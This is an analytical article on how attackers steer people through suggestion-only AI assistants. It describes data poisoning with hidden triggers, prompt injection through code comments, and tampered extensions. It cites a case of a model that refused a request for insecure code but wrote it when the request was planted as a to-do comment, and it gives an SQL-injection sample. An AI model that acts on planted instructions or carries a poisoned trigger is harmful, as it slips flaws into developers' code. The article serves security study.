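# Steering people through AI suggestions: attacks in which the user carries out the harmful act

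## How a suggestion becomes an act

A suggestion-only assistant is an AI tool that proposes text, code or commands but leaves every action, such as saving a file or sending an email, to a person. Programmers see its suggestions as grey text ahead of the cursor, and email users see them as ready-made replies under a message. An attacker who wants to do harm through such a tool has to influence what it proposes, and the attack works only if the user accepts the proposal. A manipulated suggestion is a proposal that an attacker has caused, directly or indirectly, to serve the attacker's aim.

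Agentic coding tools, by contrast, edit files and run commands themselves, with the developer's privileges. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) explains that hidden instructions in an imported file can therefore lead directly to stolen credentials. Programming has moved a long way towards agents. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey, run from May to July 2026, in which professional developers attributed on average about 47% of their previous month's code to agents alone, 38% to their own writing with some AI assistance, and 27% to their own writing without any. The averages add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges. The 38% includes completions and pasted chat answers, along with anything else respondents counted as assistance.

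The main forms of suggestion-only assistant differ in what acceptance consists of.

| Form | What appears | How the person accepts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline code completion | The rest of a line or function, at the cursor | Presses Tab | The code enters the file and runs later |
| Next edit suggestion | A change to existing code, possibly elsewhere in the project | Presses Tab, sometimes after a jump to the new place | The edit changes the file |
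| Chat answer | A code snippet or a terminal command in a separate window | Copies and pastes | The code enters the file, or the command runs at once |
| Smart reply or drafting tool | A short reply, or sentences of a draft | Taps it, or leaves it in the text | The message goes out under the person's name |
| Search autocomplete | Possible queries under the search box | Clicks one | Results arrive for a query the person did not compose |

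A pasted command takes effect immediately, while a bad line of code may wait weeks for testing and review, which gives other people a chance to notice it. A search suggestion does little until the user also picks a page and believes it. Suggestions also differ in whether the user asked for them. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts chat assistants, which produce code only on request, with next edit suggestions, which appear unrequested and are based on guessing the developer's intent from cursor movements and recent edits.

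### The loop

Every suggestion starts with context, the material that the tool collects and passes to the model. Lyu and colleagues examined the published code of two editors, Visual Studio Code with GitHub Copilot and Zed. They found that the context for a next edit suggestion includes the code around the cursor, definitions from other files, recently viewed code and the history of recent edits, even text that the developer typed and then undid. Users rarely see what is collected. In one case they describe, a developer briefly opened a configuration file that held a secret key, and the editor later suggested the key in plain text. Excluding the file from the editor's index did not help, because recently viewed code reached the model by another path. No attacker was involved, but the case shows that a user may know little about what a suggestion is based on.

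The tool then fits the collected pieces into a template and sends the resulting prompt to the model. *XOXO* (2025), a paper on attacks that exploit automatic context gathering, describes this prompt as a flat string of code snippets and instructions that doesn't mark who wrote which part. The model generates a continuation or a rewrite of the text around the cursor. The editor compares the model's version with the original and displays the differences, often as "ghost text", greyed-out characters that are not yet part of the file.

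The person then decides whether to accept the suggestion. In the editors that Lyu and colleagues studied, the developer presses Tab to accept a suggestion or Escape to dismiss it, and can also edit it after accepting. An accepted edit goes directly into the code and becomes ordinary source text. It runs with the developer's permissions when the developer runs the program, and with those of the company's server when the company deploys it. Similarly, a pasted command can do whatever the user's account can do, and an accepted reply is sent from the user's own address.

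In the suggestion loop, the model proposes an action but cannot carry it out, so the person does. The person serves as what engineers call the actuator, like the valve in a heating system that lets hot water through when the thermostat detects that a room is too cold. The person also supplies the authority to act. When an employee with a valid login changes a file they are allowed to change, access controls that keep strangers out won't block the change, and it will be recorded under the employee's name.

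Unlike a valve, which opens whenever the signal arrives, a person can read a suggestion and refuse it. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, treat the developer as the "final line of defense" for this reason. How well this defense works depends first on conditional acceptance, the chance that a person accepts a suggestion given that it is manipulated or wrong, and then on survival, the chance that an accepted flaw remains after editing, testing and review.

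### Where an attacker can enter

**Training data.** In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Coding models learn from public repositories to which anyone can contribute, so an attacker can publish projects that contain insecure code and wait for a model's developer to collect them. Oh and colleagues also describe a shorter way, in which the attacker builds a poisoned model and offers it for download on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. The planted behaviour typically appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a fixed word or something looser, such as a sentence structure. If the trigger is a word that programmers normally type for a certain task, they will activate it without noticing. On other inputs the model performs as well as before, which makes the poisoning hard to detect.

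**Files and pages that the model reads.** Context injection means placing misleading content in what a model reads when it makes a suggestion, such as an open file or a comment in copied code. The attacker needs no access to the model or its training. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, divide the model's input into a region *D*, which the developer wrote, and a region *U*, which came from elsewhere, such as imported files, forum snippets or the output of other models. The model draws its suggestion from π(· | *D* ∪ *U*), the probability distribution over possible completions given both regions together. The union does not show where each sentence came from. A request for an insecure shortcut in a *U* comment therefore has the same standing as a request from the developer, unless something outside the model distinguishes them.

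Munir and colleagues give an example from July 2026 in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request for code that would let user input set administrator attributes, but wrote such code when the same request appeared as a to-do comment in a completion task. Both this single example and their larger experiments stop at the model's output, so they don't measure conditional acceptance. Planted content can also work without containing an instruction. The attack in *XOXO* rewrites existing code without changing the program's behaviour, but still alters what the assistant generates from it.

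**The plug-in or service in between.** Most people reach a model through an editor extension or a web service. Whoever controls the extension can change a suggestion before it reaches the screen, even if the model is sound. Prompts and responses also cross a network, and *XOXO* notes that standard proxy software can intercept them. An attacker who can already tamper with a developer's connection probably has other options, so a malicious extension looks like the more useful route.

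The **operator**, the company that runs the assistant, chooses the model, writes its standing instructions, decides what context to collect and filters the suggestions. An operator with an aim of its own, or a single employee with the right access, can bias what every user sees without breaking into anything. This may be the most important entry point for drafting tools and search autocomplete, because a slanted sentence can be good English and there is no test suite to catch the slant.

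### Two database queries

Code does have tests, but they often look for the wrong thing. Oh and colleagues asked developers to write a function that fetches all students with a given major from a university database. Here are two ways to do it in Python, with the query itself in SQL, the standard language for databases:

```
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM students WHERE major = '" + major + "'")

cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM students WHERE major = %s", (major,))
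```

The upper line pastes whatever the user typed into the middle of the command. The lower line leaves a placeholder, `%s`, and passes the user's text separately, so the database treats the text as a value and never as part of the command.

Both lines would pass a functional test that searches for "Physics" and checks that the physics students come back. But if someone searches for "Women's Studies", the apostrophe in the joined query ends the quoted text after "Women", and the database tries to interpret the rest as SQL. An innocent user gets an error message, but a hostile one can put their own SQL after the apostrophe. MITRE's *CWE-89* describes cases in which this exposes other users' records or deletes a whole table, and recommends the placeholder as the remedy.

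CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard numbered list of software weakness types, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. This flaw, SQL injection, is number 89 on the list. It is well known but remains unsolved, and it ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

The joined query is close to ideal for an attacker because it works. *CWEval* (2025) points out that developers quickly find and discard code that fails but often miss vulnerabilities in code that works. The survey by Lyu and colleagues is consistent with this. Of 269 respondents, most of them professional developers, 57.2% said they mainly check whether suggested code does its job, and 12.3% said they explicitly check its security.

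Static analysis could catch what a functional test misses. It searches source code for known insecure patterns, such as the joined query, without running the code. Its coverage is uneven. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation of code from GitHub Copilot in which the static analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%. The alternative is dynamic testing, which runs the program on hostile input and observes the result, but someone has to think of that input first.

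### Attacks and ordinary mistakes

A model can propose the joined query with no attacker involved. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested models on 119 short coding tasks that each involve a security-relevant operation but don't mention security. They measured the share of attempts that passed the functional tests but failed the security tests. For the newest flagship models in their study, released between February and July 2026, this share ranged from 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The tasks were designed to probe weak spots, so these are not rates for everyday code.

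If a criminal later finds and exploits one of those flaws, nobody steered the developer into introducing it. In an attack through suggestions, someone arranges for the flaw to appear and so knows in advance what to look for. This distinction can be less clear when model errors are predictable. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested fail in the same way on log injection, a flaw that lets an outsider forge entries in a program's log. An attacker could guess that this flaw is present without having influenced any model.

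The distinction matters most when counting. People also write insecure code unaided, and the baseline flaw rate (how often they leave the same flaw when there is no attack) can be very high. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, ten developers did the student-records task without an assistant. All ten programs worked, but nine were open to SQL injection, so an attacker who planted that flaw could raise the rate only slightly.

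Those nine developers also complicate the most common explanation for why people accept bad suggestions, automation bias. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it in the *International AI Safety Report* as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from an automated aid, such as pressing Tab on the joined query. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this could happen in an editor when the tool proposes the first steps of a security fix and then stops, and the developer takes the lack of further suggestions to mean that the fix is complete.

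But the nine wrote the flaw without any such advice. A developer who accepts the same query from an assistant may be trusting the tool too much, or may not know that joining strings to build a query is dangerous. The acceptance looks the same in both cases, so researchers need a comparison group working without the assistant to find out how much the suggestion contributed.

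## How often suggestions are accepted, and what follows from the rate

A company that runs a code editor can log which suggestions it displays and calculate an acceptance rate, the share that users accept. Published rates from 2025 and 2026 range from about 10% to 49%. These rates describe ordinary use without an attacker, and they count trivial and critical suggestions alike. An attacker cares more narrowly about how often users accept one particular flaw and how often it then stays in the code.

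### Published acceptance rates

The most recent account of GitHub Copilot's suggestions is Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). Microsoft sorts displayed suggestions by whether the user accepted, explicitly dismissed, or ignored them. It then compares product versions in randomized experiments and reports the relative change in each count per user. These changes show whether a new version does better than the old one, but not what share of suggestions users accept.

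Microsoft found that completions at the cursor make up more than 70% of the occasions for an edit, and that users are more likely to dismiss next edit suggestions than completions at the cursor. If Copilot began to show more next edit suggestions, its overall acceptance rate would probably fall, even if users were no more careful than before.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed about 66,000 inline completions that 113 developers at one large technology company saw over six months. The developers rejected most of them. The reported error rates of the paper's model for predicting acceptance imply that developers accepted only about 10% of the suggestions in the most recent fifth of the log. The paper cites an early study of Copilot in which developers accepted about 30%.

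Google has reported much higher acceptance rates. *Smart Paste* (Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature of Google's internal code editor that suggests corrections to code a developer has just pasted. Over four months, developers accepted 45% of its suggestions by pressing Tab. The acceptance rate for the same model was 49% in a tool for database scripts and 35% in a notebook environment, where code sits in separate cells. The average accepted suggestion changed only about 22 characters. Part of the gap between Google's 45% and the 10% in Jiang and colleagues' log probably comes from timing. Smart Paste appears only after a paste, and Google's developers edited 72% of pastes by hand anyway, so they often wanted a correction already.

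The companies also calculate acceptance rates differently. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) and *Mellum* (2025), which covers code completion in JetBrains editors, divide accepted suggestions by all suggestions shown. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) leaves out rejected suggestions that were displayed too briefly. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) divides accepted suggestions by the sum of accepted and rejected ones, so the result depends on whether a suggestion that the developer typed past counts as rejected. Suppose an editor shows 100 suggestions, and the user accepts 30, dismisses 20 and types past 50. The acceptance rate is 30% if the company counts all suggestions shown and 60% if it counts only those the user accepted or dismissed.

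*Mellum* also measures the ratio of completed code, the share of all written code that came from completion. This ratio may be the better guide to an attacker's reach, because a tool can have a high acceptance rate and still contribute very little code. Smart Paste has a 45% acceptance rate but accounts for slightly over 1% of all code written at Google.

### What happens after the Tab key

People often change or delete what they have accepted. Nguyen and colleagues found that 58% of the characters Smart Paste added were still in the file 30 minutes later, compared with 54% for Google's ordinary code completion. Microsoft similarly counts how many accepted Copilot characters the user has not reverted 30 seconds and 5 minutes later.

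*Trust dynamics in AI-assisted development* (Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ten developers observed kept only 52% of the original suggestions. The paper uses this number to illustrate how often developers change their minds, so it most likely describes suggestions that they had first decided to use. It is close to Google's figures, but those are based on characters rather than suggestions, and ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

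Developers sometimes accept a suggestion and then rewrite it. In interviews for *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), they often described suggestions as drafts. They moved back and forth between reading the task, generating suggestions and changing the code. Nguyen and colleagues saw similar behavior at Google, where the acceptance rate rose over time although the model stayed the same. Developers had begun to accept imperfect suggestions because making a small correction was quicker than fixing the pasted code themselves.

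Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of growing trust, and Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues (2024), also at Google, used the acceptance rate as a proxy for trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) objects to equating the two. A developer can accept a suggestion without trusting it, intending to check it afterwards. The objection seems right. Someone who treats suggestions as drafts gives each one a second look, which can help security, but that look may have nothing to do with the flaw. If a developer accepts the joined database query and then renames a variable in it, the log records a modified suggestion, but the query is as open to SQL injection as before.

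*To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) sets out finer categories for such logs. It distinguishes between accepting a suggestion without changes, accepting and then modifying it, and accepting and then deleting it, and it records how long the suggestion was on screen before the user acted. It also adds attention checks, which are deliberately incorrect lines that the tool offers as normal suggestions and that users fail by accepting. Failure rates on these checks come much closer to conditional acceptance than ordinary telemetry does, because the researchers know the line is wrong. They would still be an imperfect guide to attacks, since a plainly incorrect line is easier to notice than one that works but is insecure.

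Asking developers how they work is a poor substitute for logs. JetBrains Research (2026) compared two years of log data with surveys and interviews and concluded that AI tools change how developers work in ways the developers often do not notice.

### How much harm an attack adds

Acceptance and survival matter to an attacker only in combination, and only to the extent that the flaw would not have appeared anyway. A short formula puts these together. Its unit is the security-relevant opportunity, a moment when a developer is writing code in which a given flaw could occur, such as a database query that uses text from a web form. Four quantities describe what happens there:

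- *m* is the chance that the assistant shows a manipulated suggestion.
- *a* is conditional acceptance of that suggestion.
- *s* is the survival of an accepted flaw.
- *b* is the baseline flaw rate, counted after review.

Without an attack, the chance of a flaw is *b*. With an attack, there are three ways to reach the end of the process. The developer may see the manipulated suggestion and accept it, in which case the flaw remains with probability *s*. The developer may see it and reject it. Or the manipulated suggestion may never appear. The formula assumes that in both of these last cases the developer falls back to the baseline, *b*. The total chance of a flaw under attack is then

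*m* × [*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *b*] + (1 − *m*) × *b*

which simplifies to *b* + *m* × *a* × (*s* − *b*). Subtracting the *b* that would have occurred anyway leaves the harm that the attack adds per opportunity:

***m* × *a* × (*s* − *b*)**

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Each row has 10,000 opportunities, *m* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.5, so developers see 5,000 manipulated suggestions and half of the accepted flaws survive.

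| Invented case | Manipulated suggestions accepted | Flaws that survive | Flaws the same people would have left anyway | Added flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.1 | 1,500 | 750 | 150 | 600 |
| *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.1 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 |
| *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.5 | 1,500 | 750 | 750 | 0 |

Added harm rises in proportion to the acceptance rate, but a high baseline can reduce it to zero. In the bottom row, the attack succeeds in that 750 planted flaws survive, but the code is no worse overall than it would have been otherwise. The attacker may still gain something, because they know which flaw to look for. Added harm would be negative if *s* were below *b*, which could happen if reviewers checked AI-generated code more strictly than code that colleagues wrote by hand. For flaws that nobody introduces by accident, such as a connection to the attacker's own server, *b* is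 close to zero and every surviving flaw is an added one.

It's easy to use the wrong number for *b*, which is a rate after review. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, nine out of ten developers wrote an injectable query without an assistant, but that rate was measured when they finished the task, before any review. If *u* is the chance that people write the flaw unaided, and their own flaws survive review as often as suggested ones, then *b* = *u* × *s* and the added harm becomes *m* × *a* × *s* × (1 − *u*). With *u* = 0.9, only a tenth of the surviving planted flaws are additional. The bottom row of the table, where *b* equals *s*, therefore describes a flaw that everyone would have written without help.

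The right comparison for a manipulated assistant is usually the same assistant without the tampering, because ordinary suggestions contain flaws too. Comparing it with people working without an assistant measures the effect of using a manipulated assistant instead of none.

The fallback assumption could be wrong in either direction. A developer who rejects an insecure query may still copy the idea and write something similar, which would make the true harm larger than the formula gives. Or the suggestion may look odd enough to remind the developer that queries can be dangerous, which would make the true harm smaller.

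The people who accept a flaw may differ from those who reject it. Developers who don't know that joined queries are unsafe are more likely to accept one, and also more likely to write one themselves. Strictly, then, *b* should be the baseline among those who accept. In the top row of the table, if that group would have left the flaw 30% of the time instead of 10%, the attack adds 300 flaws, not 600. An experiment that reports only an average baseline for all its participants will therefore tend to overstate the added harm.

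### Why the average acceptance rate is not *a*

The first problem with using a published rate of 30% or 45% as *a* is that security-related suggestions may be too rare to affect it much. Suppose that one in every hundred displayed suggestions touches on security (again an invented figure). Whether developers accepted all of the insecure ones or none, the overall acceptance rate would change by at most one percentage point. The overall rate therefore gives almost no information about how people treat the suggestions that an attacker would manipulate.

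A rejection is also weak evidence about the quality of the code. In pilot studies for *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, developers who rejected a suggestion within 0.3 seconds had consistently dismissed it without considering it. In Google's Smart Paste, the editor originally hid a suggestion as soon as the developer moved the cursor or scrolled. When Nguyen and colleagues kept each suggestion on the screen for at least 2 seconds, acceptance rose by 30.4%, so many earlier suggestions had gone unaccepted because they disappeared too soon. Microsoft kept the same Copilot model and changed only the editor, so that ignored suggestions no longer reappeared, and dismissals per user fell by 22.40%.

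When developers do read a suggestion, they usually consider whether it fits what they were about to write. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which the similarity between a suggestion and the code the developer eventually wrote was one of the strongest predictors of acceptance. In their own data, acceptance was lower in newer versions of the editor, and the company attributed this to the model falling behind changes in its software libraries.

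This matters because an attacker can add a flaw without changing how well a suggestion fits. If the manipulated suggestion does the job the developer wanted, in the same style and at the same place as the honest one, people should accept it about as often, minus the times when someone notices the flaw and rejects the suggestion because of it. Developers would have rejected most of the suggestions they turn down even without the flaw, so a 70% rejection rate doesn't mean that they catch 70% of manipulated suggestions.

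When a developer rejects a flawed suggestion because it fits poorly, the flaw still stays out for the moment, so a low acceptance rate gives some accidental protection. That protection is weaker than the rate implies because telemetry counts displays while the formula counts opportunities, and a developer may see several versions of the same suggestion while writing one function. If each display had an independent 30% chance of acceptance, the developer would have a 66% chance of accepting at least one of three. Displays are not independent, since someone who has just rejected a suggestion will often reject it again, so the true figure is between 30% and 66%.

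Average acceptance rates also hide large differences between people. Jiang and colleagues found that a developer's past acceptance ratio was one of the two most useful predictors of whether they would accept the next suggestion. Their model predicted these decisions correctly 97.3% of the time without examining what the suggested code did, compared with roughly 90% for a rule that always guesses "reject". Suppose half of all developers accept 10% of suggestions and the other half accept 50%. The average is 30%, but if developers treat manipulated suggestions like any others, the second group would account for five out of six accepted flaws.

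There is also reason to expect *a* to be lower than the average. Brown and colleagues list the sensitivity of the task among the factors that may affect developers' trust, and a programmer may well read suggestions more carefully when working on a login page than when formatting a table. Telemetry can't show which effect is stronger, because nobody has labelled the suggestions as safe or unsafe. Comparing them requires an experiment in which the researchers plant the flaw, as Oh and colleagues did with a poisoned assistant.

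### Why a working flaw may last longer than average

Retention figures have a similar weakness when used to estimate *s*. If 58% of added characters remain after half an hour, the share of added flaws that remain may be different. Developers delete code because it fails, clutters the file or can be replaced with a better approach, and insecure code that works doesn't get deleted for failing. Retention also counts characters, so it can fall when a developer rewrites much of a suggestion but leaves the flaw in place. For both reasons, a working but insecure line may well survive early editing more often than the average line.

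Half an hour is too early for most of the later checks, though. In many teams a change becomes a pull request, a proposed set of edits that colleagues can examine before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. It reached the goal after ten months, but the number of reviewers didn't keep pace, and each reviewer ended up with about twice as many pull requests.

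The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a review with a written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share approved without any comment stayed at around half. As a rough calculation, if we generously assume that every commented review catches the flaw and that uncommented approvals catch nothing, human review would have stopped about 39% of flaws at the start of the period and about 21% at the end.

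The company used Cursor and Claude Code. Claude Code is an agent, so this is indirect evidence about suggestion-only assistants. But the reviewers' problem was the volume of changes, and they would face the same problem whichever kind of tool had produced it. He and colleagues found no sign that reviewers were more lenient towards changes because AI had written them. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to receive a human review and attracted about 9% more human comments.

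Evidence is mixed on whether AI-assisted code gets less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting the data by contributor. Comments per line of changed code fell by about half from early 2024, for both AI-assisted and other changes. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of merged pull requests that a person had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else, so the developer who accepted the AI's suggestions was the last person to look at the code before it was merged.

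Automated review may fill some of the gap. At He and colleagues' company, it went from covering about 19% of pull requests to about 84%, and an automated reviewer set up to detect the joined-query pattern could in principle flag it every time. It is less clear how well such tools catch serious flaws. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers with AI assistance found more minor issues but no more severe defects.

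In He and colleagues' data, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change. Lenient review of faulty code would normally increase both reverts and bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects and incidents. The measures are even weaker for detecting planted flaws, because people revert a change when something breaks, and the joined query works for most inputs.

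The person who received the code may not ask about security either. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied 82,843 real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that contained generated code, and found that users asked few questions about its security. The users were a broad section of the public working with older models, and many of their programs may never have been exposed to attackers. Still, the finding fits the checking habits that Lyu and colleagues' respondents reported, which focused mainly on whether the code worked.

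Weaker review also lets through more of the flaws that people write themselves, so *b* rises with *s*. If those flaws and the attacker's pass at the same rate, the version of the formula with *u* applies, and the added harm still grows in proportion to *s* despite the rise in *b*.

### Small rates and many users

An attack that rarely succeeds can still add many flaws if it reaches enough developers. Suppose a manipulated suggestion appears at only one opportunity in a thousand, far less often than in the top row of the table, and the other values in that row stay the same. The added harm per opportunity is then 0.001 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.00012, and a single developer would probably never be affected. But Smart Paste has tens of thousands of daily users inside Google. A tool with 20,000 users who each meet one security-relevant opportunity a week would have about a million opportunities a year,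 and the attack would add roughly 125 flaws.

Failed attempts do the attacker little harm. Developers reject most suggestions in many tools, and a manipulated suggestion that they dismiss looks like an ordinary model error. It triggers no alarm and leaves nothing in the finished code. In this respect the attack resembles spam, which is profitable at very low response rates because each message costs almost nothing to send.

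An attack that puts the same flaw in many places gives defenders many chances to recognise it. If one developer in a thousand identifies a manipulated suggestion as an attack and reports it, a campaign that reaches a hundred thousand developers will produce about a hundred reports. An attacker can reduce this risk by choosing a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, but ordinary mistakes are already common without an attack, so the attack adds the least there.

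## Experiments on automation bias outside software

Researchers in aviation, medicine and military studies have measured how often people accept wrong advice, which usage logs don't show, by running experiments on cases whose right answers they know. Their results range from well under 1% of decisions to more than half, and much of that variation arises because the studies count different things.

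### From cockpits to clinics

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation psychology. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who worked without it did better. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

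Professional pilots made such errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" signals that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A developer may likewise be sincere but mistaken in claiming to have checked a suggestion.

In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews followed wrong automated instructions as often as people working alone. The experiment is only loosely comparable to code review, because both crew members had the same aid, while a reviewer usually sees the code later and without the suggestion.

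In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey use attention to explain both automation bias and complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system. Earlier work had mostly treated the two separately. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Programming with an assistant is similar, since the developer's main task is to get the program working and checking each suggestion takes attention away from it. Even a developer who looks at a suggestion may discount a warning sign, or see it without taking it in.

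In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed the evidence from healthcare and proposed a measure of automation bias that later studies have adopted. They counted "negative consultations", cases in which a person makes a correct judgement, then changes it to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) puts the rates in that review at 6% to 11%.

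### What the percentages count

Rosbach and colleagues applied this measure to pathology, where doctors examine tissue for disease. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with predictions from a working AI model. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum for a certain type of DNA test.

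In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been right without AI gave an estimate on the wrong side of the cutoff, as the AI had. In another 29, an expert corrected a wrong estimate after seeing correct AI advice. Some of the 38 may be ordinary inconsistency, because the experts never repeated the task without AI, so we can't tell how often they would have changed their answers anyway.

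The 560 estimates include many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, and neither case can produce a negative consultation. The chance that an expert gives up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one must therefore be higher than 7%, but the published counts do not show how much higher.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 questions each about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. The model's errors were its own, not planted by the researchers. Physicians abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice 17 times. That is 2% of all 736 decisions, but 35% of the 48 in which the physician was initially right and the model was wrong.

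*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, a US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 easier rounds (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

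These totals also combine rounds with right and wrong AI advice. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The table compares the different ways of counting and adds a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which the AI was rarely wrong.

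| Study | Harmful switches as a share of all advised decisions | As a share of decisions with wrong advice | As a share of cases where the person was right and the advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts | 7% (38 of 560) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lung pathology trial | 0.2% (12 of 5,264) | 10% (12 of 120) | Unknown |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 8.3% (model estimate) | Unknown |
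| Kahn and colleagues, public | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 18.2% (model estimate) | Unknown |
| Chanda and colleagues, physicians | 2% (17 of 736) | 18% (17 of 92) | 35% (17 of 48) |

The first column depends heavily on how often the advice is wrong, so it reflects the tool's quality as much as people's behaviour. The last column is the most useful for estimating the harm an attack adds, because it leaves out people who would have made the mistake anyway. It therefore approximates conditional acceptance among those who would have written safe code.

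The cadets' advantage may not come entirely from better judgement. They changed their answers less often in general, in 14% of advised rounds compared with 23% for the public. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds correct compared with 52% for the public, barely better than guessing between two options. The cadets' rate was still lower after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so military training is only one possible explanation.

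In all of these experiments except the lung pathology trial, which compared readings with and without AI, participants gave a first answer and then saw the advice. People who have already committed to an answer have a reason to defend it. Developers usually see the suggestion before working out their own answer, so acceptance could well be higher in a code editor.

### Anchoring

People can also move part of the way towards a suggestion. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Rosbach and colleagues measured it by treating the expert's final estimate as a weighted average:

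final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own first estimate + *w* × AI prediction

A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means the expert fully adopted its prediction. If an expert first estimates 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30%, *w* is 0.5. The expert has crossed the 25% line without fully accepting the prediction. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model with a separate weight for each source and found a weight of 0.44 for the AI's prediction and 0.55 for the expert's own estimate.

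Giving advice some weight is often sensible, so a positive weight does not prove bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is reasonable for well-meant, independent advice, and that people normally give advice a weight of only about 0.3. The experts gave less weight to poor predictions than to good ones, but even poor predictions moved their estimates.

Pressing Tab accepts the whole suggestion, so anchoring matters more for the code developers write after rejecting a suggestion than for the code they accept. For example, a developer might reject an insecure query and then write one modelled on it.

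### Wrong advice planted on purpose

A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 comes closer to an attack. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

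The physicians given altered recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. They named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Their training on AI did not fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unknown whether the training helped.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, which allows a rough estimate of conditional acceptance. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the 14-point gap in first diagnoses comes entirely from the other three, where it must have been about 29 points. If it also comes only from the 70% who consulted the tool, the gap among them was about 41 points, so the planted errors would have led about four in ten of them to miss a correct diagnosis. With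 22 physicians in each group, the true figure could be quite different, but this estimate is similar to the 35% from Chanda and colleagues.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a related randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

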